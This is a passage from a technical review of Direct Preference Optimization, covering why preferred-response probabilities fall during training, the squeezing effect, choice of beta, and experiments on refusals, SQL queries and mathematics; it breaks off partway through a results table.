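End-of-turn tokens and closing tags come last, so they almost always fall after the point where the chosen and rejected answers diverge. A reasoning model should write its closing tag whether or not its working is correct, yet DPO makes the tag less likely after the rejected working. Good and bad working often look alike, so the network may not fully separate the two cases, and some of the effect could carry over to good answers.

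The direction of that effect depends on how confident the model already is. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the token's own score (the number the network computes before converting scores to probabilities) is 1 minus the token's probability. Suppose the closing tag has a probability of 99.9% after correct working and 99% after incorrect working. DPO then pushes the score up with a strength of 0.001 in the first case and down with a strength of 0.01 in the second, so any part of the score that both cases share goes down. If the two probabilities were equal, the pushes on that shared part would cancel.

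These pushes are small compared with those on a token the model is unsure about, where the strength might be 0.5, but they could add up over thousands of pairs that all end with the same tag. Meta's Llama 3 team masked formatting tokens out of the DPO loss to avoid this kind of conflict.

Pairs can also teach the format directly. If two responses are identical until the preferred one writes the closing tag and the rejected one keeps going, the shared text cancels in the DPO loss, and the loss falls as the tag becomes more likely relative to the wrong continuation. Pairs in which both responses have the correct format don't provide this comparison.

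### Why the preferred response might fall

The best-known explanation for falling probabilities is the gradient argument in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2024), which two of the surveys repeat. In this argument, x₁ is the preferred response's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, and x₂ is the same ratio for the rejected response. The slope of the loss with respect to x₁ is x₂/x₁ times its slope with respect to x₂ in size, so once x₁ is larger than x₂, the loss is more sensitive to the rejected response's ratio.

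Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO lowers rejected responses faster than it raises preferred ones, so the model learns what to avoid better than what to write. Even if training could adjust the ratios x₁ and x₂ independently, as they assume, x₁ would always rise, though slowly. Their argument can therefore explain why the model is slow to learn preferred responses, but not why a preferred response would become less likely. The argument also fails at the start of training, when both ratios are 1 and the loss is equally steep in each.

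The paper, which reports no experiments, uses the same analysis to explain why DPO depends on good SFT, on the grounds that different starting points have different gradients. But its plot leaves out the reference probabilities. With those included, every run that starts from its reference model begins at the same point, x₁ = x₂ = 1.

A better explanation has to include shared parameters. Let g_w be the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters, and g_l the same for the rejected response. A small step of DPO on one pair moves the parameters in the direction g_w − g_l. The resulting change in the preferred response's log-probability is proportional to

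|g_w|² − |g_w| |g_l| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The preferred response becomes less likely when |g_l| cos θ is larger than |g_w|. If the rejected response's gradient is 25% longer, for example, this happens when the cosine is above 0.8. The rejected response's probability then falls faster still, so the margin widens and the loss improves.

The two gradients must therefore point in similar directions, and the rejected response's gradient must also be longer. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi et al., 2025) measured both conditions. Because training raises the probability of one response and lowers that of the other, similar gradients produce opposed updates to the parameters. The updates from correct and incorrect solutions on MATH, a dataset of competition problems, were much more strongly opposed than those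 from preferred and rejected responses on film reviews or a general chat dataset. The gradients of the incorrect MATH solutions were also consistently longer.

Oh and colleagues attribute the overlap to shared steps, symbols and calculations. They also argue that a response's gradient tends to grow as its probability falls, so training on wrong answers could make the imbalance worse. Their measurements fit this explanation but don't establish how many pairs meet the condition for a fall.

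Fisch and colleagues analyse a bag-of-words model in which the fall is certain to happen eventually. The model has one score per word and samples each word independently. Suppose it has five words, all equally likely at first, and trains on a single pair in which "A B C D" is preferred to "A B C E". DPO raises the score of D and lowers the score of E by the same amount.

| Log-ratio gap | "A B C D" (preferred) | "A B C E" (rejected) | "D D D D" |
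|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16% | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.20% | 0.027% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 0.060% | 0.0011% | 24% |
| 6 | 0.0070% | 0.00002% | 57% |

The preferred response gains a little and then loses most of its probability to a string of repeated Ds. The shared words A, B and C cancel in the loss, but they still become less likely because D takes probability from them at every position. With β at 0.1, all this happens by the time the margin reaches only 0.6. Fisch and colleagues prove the downward trend for an upper limit on the preferred response's probability, so the probability itself can rise briefly at first.

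The result resembles a familiar form of format drift, but a real language model can avoid it by using the preceding text. It can learn to write D after "A B C" without writing D everywhere. The bag-of-words model is an extreme case, where the word's score is the same in every position. We can't work out from the loss how close a trained language model comes to this extreme.

### What stopping early changes

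All the results about the optimum describe a limit that no training run reaches. If each response had its own score and the learning rate stayed constant, then once the margin was wide, each further unit of margin would take about 2.7 times as many steps as the last. At a margin of 5, the loss has fallen to 0.007 and the gradient's weighting factor is below 1% of its maximum. This slowdown alone means that most runs end long before any probability gets close to zero.

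β also has some effect when training stops early. A higher β reaches the same margin with a smaller log-ratio gap, so a run that ends at a given loss will have moved the policy less far from the reference. When Asadi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback with several values of β, higher values gave a smaller KL divergence from the reference, estimated from 32 sampled responses per prompt. The proof that β has no effect at the optimum is therefore a poor guide to choosing β for a real run.

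But stopping early weakens the theoretical case for DPO. The derivation that makes DPO equivalent to RLHF assumes that training can reach any possible model. Hu and colleagues (2024) prove that the two methods can have different solutions under restrictions such as early stopping, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) or the model's limited size. They tested this on a toy problem with three responses by adding the same penalty to both objectives. DPO and RLHF reached the same solution without the penalty, but their solutions moved further apart as the penalty grew.

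On exact tasks, full optimisation leads to a solution that ignores the reference model, and stopping short of it gives up the guarantee of matching RLHF. The model may still be good, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge DPO models often are, but only testing can show whether it is.

DPO also has no natural stopping point on prompts the model already handles well, because widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses lowers the loss even when the reference model is perfect. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that DPO, IPO and related losses can't improve a model on prompts where it does badly without making it worse on prompts where it was already ideal. Their proof assumes that the ideal model gives every response a probability strictly between 0 and 1. That assumption fails when only one answer is right, because the ideal model gives that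 answer a probability of 1, and widening the gap can move the model towards this ideal. The theorem is more relevant to the written reasoning around an exact answer, where many wordings are acceptable.

The best time to stop may also differ from pair to pair. Fisch and colleagues found that, in the bag-of-words model, the preferred response loses probability fastest when it closely resembles the rejected one. Stopping early enough to protect those pairs can leave the model undertrained on pairs whose responses are very different. If real models behave similarly, no single stopping point would suit every pair in a dataset that mixes one-word errors with completely wrong queries.

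## Experiments that track probabilities during DPO training

The DPO loss can fall whether the preferred response becomes more or less likely, so researchers have to record the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses separately. In most of the experiments that did this, preferred responses became less likely at some point in training, but this did not always make the outputs worse.

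### One prompt and one-token answers

The simplest experiment is by Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to reply with one token to show whether it agreed. After brief SFT, they ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt at β = 0.1, with one token as the preferred response and another as the rejected. They repeated each setting with ten prompts and discarded runs in which the loss ever rose, which left at least five runs per setting.

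| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall in the preferred token | Largest gains between the start and step 100 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | " Yes" +60, "Yes" +18, " yes" +13 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | " No" +44, " no" +40 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 99% → 77% | "Yes" +71, " Yes" +19 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | "No" +84 |
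| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | " yes" +69, "yes" +26 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | "Sure" +86 |

The third column gives the largest drop between any two points in training, not the change from start to finish. For example, when OLMo-1B was trained to prefer Yes over No, the probability of "Yes" rose from about 9% to 96% within five steps and later fell to 27%. The paper defines likelihood displacement by comparing the model before and after training, so four of the six settings don't show it, because the preferred token ended more likely than it began.

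In the other two settings, nearly all the probability moved to another spelling of the preferred word. Training had rewarded "Yes", but Llama-3-8B ended up writing "yes" in lower case, usually with a space in front. Razin and colleagues call this benign because the meaning is the same. For software that accepts only "Yes", it would be format drift, and choosing the most likely token wouldn't help, because that token is now " yes". So even one-token answers can drift in format, although ordinary DPO runs use each pair only a few times rather than a hundred.

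Probability didn't consistently fall more for pairs with similar meanings, but more of the lost probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer No over Never, "Yes" gained an average of 40 points in the first five steps across all eight stable runs. By step 25, "Yes" was no longer among the tokens that had gained most, and " no" had gained 90 points. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer Sure over Yes, "Maybe", "Perhaps", "No" and "Never" each had large early gains, but each in only one of five runs. The evidence that probability moves to opposite meanings therefore comes mostly from one small model early in training.

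The falls in probability don't depend on the SFT stage or on the exact DPO loss. Razin and colleagues also saw them in base models without SFT and in models trained with IPO. With IPO, the probability OLMo-1B gave to "No" fell from 88% to 1%.

### Why similar pairs can backfire

Razin and colleagues explain these results through the model's internal vectors. The network turns the text so far into a vector called a hidden embedding. Each token also has a vector, and its dot product with the hidden embedding gives the token's score. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, which raises the score of any token whose vector points in a similar direction.

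Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, one for negation and one for emphasis, with No at (1, 0), Never at (1.2, 1) and Yes at (−1, 0). Subtracting Never from No gives (−0.2, −1). A step equal to this difference changes the score of No by −0.2, Never by −1.24 and Yes by +0.2. The score of No rises relative to that of Never, so the loss falls, but the score of Yes rises relative to both. This happens because subtracting two similar vectors removes most of what they share, which here is the negative meaning.

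This effect requires the shared hidden embedding. Razin and colleagues prove that in the one-prompt, one-token case, the preferred token's probability would never fall if training could change only the token vectors.

For longer responses, they use a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. To calculate it, they run the model over the preferred response, take the hidden embedding from which it predicts each token, and add these up to get a vector S_w. They do the same for the rejected response to get S_l. The score is

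CHES = S_w · S_l − |S_w|²

If S_w is (2, 1) and S_l is (3, 1), the score is 7 − 5 = 2. If S_l is (1, −1) instead, the score is 1 − 5 = −4. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. The formula has the same structure as the earlier gradient condition, with S_w and S_l in place of the two gradients.

The derivation assumes that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely, and it sets a series of coefficients to 1, although only about 69% of them were positive in the models tested. Razin and colleagues therefore tested the CHES score directly. They sorted pairs from UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, another chat dataset, by score, took groups of 512 pairs at five points in the ranking and trained a model on each group. On UltraFeedback, groups with higher scores always had larger falls in the probability of preferred responses. In the lowest-scoring groups,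 preferred responses became more likely.

The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the falls. So a one-word difference between two database queries may not be a warning sign in itself, though chat replies are rarely as similar as two such queries. The CHES score depends partly on length. Over 99% of the dot products between hidden embeddings were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so a longer rejected response tends to raise the score whatever it contains.

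### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The same team then tried to teach two chat models to refuse more unsafe requests. For each of about 370 training prompts, they sampled two responses from each model. If only one response was a refusal, they marked it as preferred. Otherwise, they used a reward model to choose the better response. The models already refused often, so both responses were refusals in over 70% of pairs.

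After one epoch of DPO, the refusal rate on training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Training that lowered the probability of one particular refusal also made the models less likely to refuse in general, which is the opposite of excessive caution.

Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs (about 18) with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. DPO on those pairs raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT term to the loss did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Most of the pairs left after filtering contrasted a refusal with a compliant answer.

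This is good evidence that the choice of pairs matters, because the loss and the starting model stayed the same. But filtering also sharply reduced the amount of training. The team chose the highest learning rate that still lowered the loss over the epoch, which was 50 times higher than in the one-token experiments. A lower rate might have done less damage.

Even with filtering, the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 45.7 for Gemma and 27.7 for Llama, compared with 59.2 and 48.1 without filtering. The SFT term raised this average by 20.2 and 28.6 but improved refusals less. When many other responses would do equally well, the probability of the recorded response is a poor guide to behaviour, because a model can become less likely to write one particular refusal and still refuse more often.

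### Where the probability goes in longer responses

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a different mechanism, the "squeezing effect". When training lowers the log-probability of one token, the gradient raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. Tokens that are already likely gain the most, and once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, less likely tokens can lose probability. The table shows the effect of one large training step on four possible tokens.

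| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| B | 20% | 14% | 28% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 11% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Pushing down the unlikely token D takes far more probability from B and C than D had in total, and all of it goes to A. Pushing down A has no such side effect. So the damage should be worst when the model would hardly ever write the rejected response itself, which is common when another model or a person wrote it.

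In DPO, the gradient term for the preferred response cancels the squeezing effect wherever both responses have the same preceding text. Squeezing can therefore occur only after they diverge, so it can't explain the one-token results.

Ren and Sutherland trained six models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from each of two chat datasets. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the original responses, rephrasings, answers to other questions and random strings of words. During DPO, every response they tracked became less likely.

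To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the log-probability of the model's top choice at every position in each preferred response. Over eight epochs, the total rose from −113 to −63, faster than SFT had raised the log-probability of the preferred responses themselves (from −130 to −90).

On an exact task, the effect of squeezing would depend on the model's existing top choices. If SFT had made the right token the most likely one at every position, squeezing would make the right output even more likely. If the top choice was a repeated phrase, squeezing would strengthen the repetition. Ren and Sutherland suggest this as a reason some models repeat themselves after preference training.

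They also tested a remedy that leaves the DPO loss unchanged. They fine-tuned on both the preferred and rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely. Before DPO, this model won slightly under half its comparisons with the standard one. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies the same reasoning to on-policy pairs, whose rejected responses are likely from the start because the model wrote them.

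Later papers disagree about the cause of squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, attributes it to an unregulated gradient from rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability. It concludes that preference optimisation is not inherently flawed. That gradient does, however, come from the standard DPO loss. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to directions in which the loss has high curvature and proposes changing the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter updates.

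Removing the push against rejected responses could also have a downside. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) examined the two halves of the DPO gradient separately. The half that lowers the probability of rejected responses hindered progress on unfamiliar data early in training but helped later, which may partly explain why DPO generalises better than SFT.

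### From small experiments to full training runs

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several proposed causes of likelihood displacement, including pairs of similar responses, the initial SFT model, limited model capacity and many training examples. Razin and colleagues found displacement even when training on one example with single-token responses, so neither long responses nor conflicts between examples are necessary. Their experiment doesn't measure how often displacement happens in a normal run, where thousands of other pairs also change the parameters and each pair appears only a few times.

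Some of the 2026 evidence comes from models as small as the earlier ones. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found falling probabilities and squeezing in the 410-million-parameter Pythia, which Ren and Sutherland had already used. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium, an older model of similar size, on 100 chat pairs for 1,000 epochs. The average log-probability fell from −247 to −308 for preferred responses and from −259 to −437 for rejected ones. More than half of the drop for preferred responses came in the first 100 epochs, but even 100 epochs is far more than a normal run uses.

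*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) comes closest to testing a realistic training run. It trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, and measured how the probability of each of the 92,900 preferred responses changed. After one epoch, a significant portion had become much less likely, and their probabilities fell further with more training. Displacement is therefore not limited to tiny models or to training for many epochs.

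*ACPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model that handles images and text, where the implicit reward of preferred responses rose briefly and then declined to about +2. An implicit reward above zero means that a response is more likely than under the reference model, so the preferred responses lost only part of their earlier gain.

Most of these measurements use chat replies or summaries, where the exact probability of one response hardly matters. A log-probability of −247 is a chance of about 1 in 10^107, so GPT-2 Medium would never have written those preferred responses word for word, before or after DPO. But on a near-deterministic task, a fall in the preferred response's probability can mean more errors when the model samples at random.

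### Mathematics and poetry with Baichuan2

*3D-Properties* begins with a toy model, a small neural network that chooses among ten responses to each of four prompts. Four of the responses are preferred, four are rejected, and two never appear in the preference data. In the main run, the eight responses in the data each started with a probability of 12%. Over 500 epochs, the preferred responses first gained probability and then lost it, while the two unseen responses gained. *3D-Properties* says that repeated training on the same pairs makes the effect stronger in the toy model than in real models.

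The experiments on real models used the 13- and 33-billion-parameter versions of Baichuan2, a Chinese and English series. The study used 5,826 pairs built on problems from MATH and trained for one epoch at β = 0.1. It compared four combinations of data sources. The preferred solution came from either Baichuan2-33B or the dataset's own answers, and the rejected one came from either Baichuan2-33B or a weaker Qwen model. GPT-4 graded answers to 2,000 test problems. The table shows how many answers received full marks and how the average log-probability per token of the preferred responses changed.

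| Preferred from / rejected from | Full marks, 13B | Full marks, 33B | Change in preferred, 13B | Change in preferred, 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 6.0% | 25.7% | – | – |
| Baichuan2 / Baichuan2 | 7.9% | 29.9% | −0.050 | −0.003 |
| Dataset / Baichuan2 | 4.8% | 29.2% | +0.051 | +0.158 |
| Baichuan2 / Qwen | 4.3% | 28.2% | +0.068 | +0.002 |
| Dataset / Qwen | 3.2% | 28.6% | +0.085 | +0.057 |

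Preferred responses became less likely only in the setting with the best scores. In the three settings where the 13B model got worse at mathematics, its preferred responses became more likely. So likelihood displacement didn't cause the loss of accuracy here.

*3D-Properties* offers another explanation, that accuracy suffers when rejected responses lose probability too quickly. The 33B results fit this explanation, since settings where that probability fell more slowly scored higher. The 13B results fit only partly. The setting with the slowest fall scored highest, but among the other three, slower falls went with lower scores.

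The paper attributes the best results to on-policy data, but only the 33B model was trained on its own responses. The 13B model was also trained on the 33B model's responses, on the assumption that the two models produce similar responses. The log-probabilities don't support this, since the preferred responses averaged −0.92 per token under the 13B model and −0.36 under the 33B model. The 13B results do show that the same loss and settings can raise or lower accuracy depending on the pairs.

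The instruction-following tests are more directly relevant to format. The study trained the 33B model to write Chinese poems, which have strict rules on line count, line length, rhyme and tone, and slogans with a required word count. A rule-based program scored the poems. DPO improved every measure: the score for the right number of lines rose from 0.75 to 0.93, for line length from 0.61 to 0.75, and for the slogan's word count from 0.34 to 0.45. DPO can therefore teach a format when the preference pairs reflect its rules, though PPO did better on every measure except the number of lines, where it reached 0.91.

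The paper's main remedy, Flex-DPO, uses a smaller β for the rejected response than for the preferred one, to slow the fall in the rejected response's probability. With β set to 0.08 for rejected responses and 0.1 for preferred ones, the share of MATH answers with full marks rose from 29.9% to 30.1%, a gain of about four problems out of 2,000. On SuperCLUE-Math, it rose from 80.2% to 81.2%. Poem scores peaked with the rejected β at around 0.08 and fell at lower values. The paper also proposes adding an SFT loss and reports promising results with the toy model.

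### Changing β on three 7B models

In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run lasted 200 steps with four pairs per step and updated only a small set of added parameters. Training started from base models, with no separate SFT stage, and the paper doesn't name the preference dataset.

Pollanen treats a higher β as stronger pressure to follow the preferences, but in the DPO derivation a higher β keeps the model closer to the reference model. A higher β also strengthens the gradient at the start of training, though AdamW, the optimiser Pollanen used, largely cancels such differences in scale. The results show what happened at each β, but they don't show that stronger preference training caused it.

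In Llama-2-7B, settings with a wider preference margin had lower logic scores, with a correlation of −0.91 across the 13 values of β. Choosing the Llama-2-7B model with the widest margin could therefore mean choosing the one with the worst logic score. In Mistral-7B, the correlation was +0.27.

The logic score comes from only three questions (two syllogisms and one ordering problem). Pollanen compared the length-adjusted log-probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, rather than having the models write answers, and averaged the differences. A positive score means the correct answers were more likely on average. A correlation doesn't measure the size of a change, and the paper describes Llama-2-7B's logic score as flat across the settings, so its correlation of −0.91 reflects a consistent but small change.

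Mistral-7B's average logic score was positive at β values of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, and negative at every other value tested, including 0.009. Pollanen presents this as a narrow band in which logic improves. The positive scores were between 0.04 and 0.16. At a β of 0.006, five runs that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of about 0.13, so chance could account for much of the band. At 0.010, the model also favoured the wrong answer on two of the three questions, and the average was positive only because of a large score on the third.

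Mistral-7B also did best on GSM8K at a β of 0.02. Its logic score at that β is −0.02 in the paper's table, although the text describes it as "strongly negative".

To test whether damage persists, Pollanen trained Mistral-7B for 200 steps at a β of 0.02 and another 200 at 0.01, and compared the result with a model trained for only 200 steps at 0.01. Over five seeds, the average logic score was −0.12 for the first model and +0.29 for the second (p = 0.032 on a paired t-test). However, the first model trained for twice as long, and the comparison doesn't include a model trained for 400 steps at 0.01, so longer training alone could explain the difference.

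Four further questions tested format, including valid JSON (a structured data format) and strict true-or-false answers. Mistral-7B's average score dropped from +4.44 at a β of 0.0005 to −0.62 at 0.001 and −1.24 at 0.1. If a higher β preserved the format, the score should have risen. But each value comes from one seed, and the +4.44 isn't a baseline because that model had already been trained with DPO. At a β of 0.01, one true-or-false question scored −4.48 and made the average negative, while both questions with positive scores involved JSON.

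## Tests on tasks with checkable answers: SQL, mathematics and code

Software can check database queries, mathematics answers and programs, so researchers can count how many a model gets right before and after DPO. These counts show whether its outputs get worse, while log-probabilities show only how DPO changes the model. In these tests, DPO cut one model's pass rate to zero, hardly affected several others and raised one model's accuracy by ten points.

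### SQL queries without written reasoning

*Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* tests DPO on ten open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters. The researchers used BIRD, a benchmark of questions about large, realistic databases, with 9,428 for training and 1,534 for testing. They first fine-tuned each model to write only the SQL query, with no explanation. To build preference pairs, they sampled 16 queries per training question and paired one that returned the reference result with one that didn't. Questions whose queries were all right or all wrong gave no pair. This left about 1,500 to 2,500 pairs per model, on which they ran DPO for eight epochs at β = 0.1.

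The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step. The sampled figures average 16 random samples per question. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which the models wrote their reasoning before the query.

| Model | Query only, greedy: SFT → DPO | Query only, sampled: SFT → DPO | With reasoning, greedy: SFT → DPO |
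|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-LLM 7B | 51.8 → 51.2 | 47.9 → 49.1 | 54.3 → 55.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 → 59.8 | 56.1 → 57.2 | 56.8 → 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8 → 59.0 | 55.1 → 55.7 | 57.4 → 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.3 → 63.5 | 62.3 → 62.6 | 63.2 → 65.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.6 → 60.9 | 56.9 → 58.8 | 61.5 → 63.8 |
| Code Llama 7B | 57.0 → 55.7 | 54.3 → 55.5 | 58.2 → 61.3 |
| Code Llama 13B | 60.0 → 60.2 | 56.7 → 57.9 | 62.0 → 63.9 |
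| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.6 → 61.3 | 59.4 → 60.6 | 60.8 → 63.4 |
| CodeS 7B | 56.8 → 56.6 | 53.7 → 54.6 | 56.7 → 57.5 |
| CodeS 15B | 58.3 → 58.2 | 55.6 → 56.2 | 58.6 → 61.1 |

With greedy decoding, query-only DPO lowered accuracy in six of the ten models, but five of those drops were smaller than one percentage point. One point is about 15 questions, and CodeS 15B answered one or two fewer questions correctly.

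The researchers' error analysis of Qwen2.5 7B allows a rough estimate of the noise. It lists 86 questions that the model got right only after DPO and 62 that it got right only before. (These counts imply a gain of 1.6 points, but the table reports 0.2.) If each of those 148 changes had been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, chance alone would typically move the score by about 12 questions, or 0.8 points. Even the largest fall in the table, 1.3 points for Code Llama 7B, is less than twice that.

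The falls may not be pure chance, because the researchers report that models which got worse tended to keep getting worse as training went on. However, they chose each SFT checkpoint by its score on the same 1,534 questions, which slightly inflates the SFT scores.

With single random samples, all ten models improved, by about one point on average. DPO made correct queries a little more likely overall, but seldom enough to change the model's top choice from wrong to right. The finding that query-only DPO harms most models therefore holds for greedy decoding and for majority votes over 16 samples, where six models also got worse, but not for single random samples.

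### Queries that no longer run

The format results for Qwen2.5 7B are much worse than its accuracy suggests. After query-only DPO, the share of its queries that would not run rose from 2.0% to 19.6%, and the average query grew from 173 to 219 characters. One broken query had the right conditions, but they were written in Chinese, which the database couldn't read. The training data contained no Chinese. Another query repeated the word "alignment" over and over, and others had unmatched brackets or missing spaces.

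These figures probably don't describe the model in the table. A failure rate of 19.6% would be about 300 queries, but the analysis of greedy outputs lists only two new syntax errors and seven new queries with a nonexistent table or column. The paper doesn't state which checkpoint or decoding method produced the 19.6%. A late checkpoint could explain the figure, because this model's accuracy peaked during DPO and then dropped.

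The researchers also sampled outputs after each epoch and found that the outputs' average implicit reward kept rising after accuracy had started to fall. They call this reward hacking and interpret it as the model mistakenly scoring its later outputs as better.

The rising curve has a simpler interpretation. By definition, the implicit reward averaged over a model's own outputs is β times the model's KL divergence from its reference, so the rise means that the model kept moving away from the reference. The DPO loss encourages this when one response is always preferred.

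Changing the loss or its settings made little difference. On the same model, accuracy was 1.2 points below SFT with a β of 0.05 and 1.0 point below with a β of 0.2. It was 1.2 points above SFT with an added NLL term, and 1.0 point above with KTO, a related loss that uses individual responses marked good or bad. Building the pairs from a smaller model's queries lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Given the noise estimated above, these results don't establish that any of the changes helped or hurt.

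### What changed when the models wrote out their reasoning

The researchers suspected the data because text-to-SQL datasets contain only the final query, without the worked solutions that mathematics datasets usually include. They gave GPT-4o-mini each training question with its reference query and had it write 16 step-by-step solutions. They fine-tuned the ten models on these, sampled new solutions from each model and built pairs as before, labelling each solution by the result of its final query. The DPO loss, β and learning rates stayed the same.

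This time DPO improved all ten models, by 0.8 to 4.5 points with greedy decoding. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share of queries that would not run fell from 7.6% to 5.1%, and accuracy after DPO was between 61.6% and 61.9% at all three values of β. DPO also fixed more of the errors caused by overlooking a detail, such as a missing `DISTINCT`. It corrected 12 of 30 errors involving duplicate or missing values, compared with 3 of 31 under query-only training. But it also introduced 19 new queries with invented table or column names, compared with seven under query-only training.

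Part of the gain from DPO made up for losses that chain of thought caused at the SFT stage. Chain of thought raised the failure rate of Qwen2.5 7B from 2.0% to 7.6% before DPO began, and even after DPO the rate was more than double that of the query-only SFT model. Accuracy after SFT was also lower with chain of thought in five of the ten models. The effect is clearest when a weak model writes the solutions. When a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote them, DPO raised accuracy from 40.9% to 59.1%, but query-only SFT reached 58.8% without DPO.

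A fairer comparison is between the final chain-of-thought model and the query-only SFT model. On this comparison, all ten models still gained 0.7 to 4.3 points, with an average of 2.7.

This is strong evidence that DPO doesn't inherently fail on SQL, because different data turned small, mixed changes into consistent gains while the loss and its settings stayed the same. It doesn't prove that reasoning caused the gains, although *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* calls the missing reasoning the root cause of the failure. The chain-of-thought models also had 16 times as many SFT examples, started DPO from different weights and trained on different pairs.

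Length could matter too. The reference queries averaged 44 tokens and the written solutions 404. A log-ratio gap of 20 (a margin of 2 at β = 0.1), spread evenly, is 0.45 per token over 44 tokens and 0.05 over 404, so the log-ratio of each token in a long solution needs to change much less. If length were the whole explanation, raising β to 0.2 should have helped the query-only model, because it halves the gap needed for the same margin, but accuracy fell, though by an amount that could be noise. A test with long text that contains no useful reasoning would separate the effect of length from that of reasoning.

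### A larger SQL experiment

In *ExCoT*, Zhai, Xu and colleagues (2025) at the software company Snowflake ran a similar experiment with larger models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on correct solutions written by GPT-4o, which had not seen the reference queries. They then ran three rounds of DPO with chain of thought, the first on GPT-4o's correct and incorrect solutions and the next two on pairs sampled from the model itself.

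They published both accuracy and the share of queries that ran, so wrong answers can be separated from queries that failed to run. The table gives this breakdown for the BIRD test questions, in per cent.

| Llama 3.1 70B | Correct | Ran but wrong | Failed to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query only, SFT | 62.0 | 32.7 | 5.3 |
| Query only, after DPO | 60.0 | 36.8 | 3.3 |
| Chain of thought, SFT | 58.1 | 33.1 | 8.8 |
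| Chain of thought, DPO on GPT-4o's solutions | 66.3 | 32.2 | 1.5 |
| Chain of thought, two more rounds on its own solutions | 68.5 | 30.0 | 1.5 |

Without chain of thought, accuracy fell between SFT and DPO by 2.1 points on BIRD and by 2.0 points on Spider, an easier SQL benchmark. The paper describes these results as small gains because it compares them with the model before SFT. But the format did not collapse. Fewer queries failed to run on BIRD after DPO, and on Spider the failure rate rose only from 1.35% to 1.86%. The model lost accuracy because more of its working queries returned the wrong result, which is a different problem from the broken queries of Qwen2.5 7B.

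With chain of thought, the first round of DPO mostly fixed the format of the queries. The share of correct answers rose by 8.2 points while the share of failed queries fell by 7.3. Zhai and colleagues argue that better-formed queries can't account for the gains, since over 90% of queries ran from the start. This argument is convincing for the last two rounds, when accuracy rose by 2.2 points and the failure rate didn't change, but much less convincing for the first.

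As in the smaller models, chain of thought had made SFT worse on both measures. The whole procedure gained 6.5 points over the query-only SFT model.

The choice of pairs mattered most when GPT-4o had written the solutions. Zhai and colleagues reached 66.3% accuracy by pairing the correct and incorrect solutions that differed most, compared with 64.1% for random pairs and 62.0% for the most similar pairs. In a round that used the model's own solutions, the three accuracies were within a point, and the most similar pairs did best. So near-identical pairs can limit DPO's gains, but even the worst choice left the model well above its SFT accuracy of 58.1%.

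The number of useful pairs also fell as the model improved, from over 2,000 to about 560 by a third round of training on its own solutions. Further rounds brought little or no gain.

### Mathematics: DPO against other offline methods

Oh and colleagues compared DPO with seven other ways of training on a fixed set of solutions. They sampled eight solutions to each of 12,000 MATH training problems, marked them by their final answers and discarded problems where all eight were right or all were wrong. They then tested three models on seven sets of problems, ranging from school arithmetic to the AIME, a hard American competition. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

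| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.75 | 43.56 | 29.63 |
| SFT on correct solutions | 40.79 | 45.73 | 28.96 |
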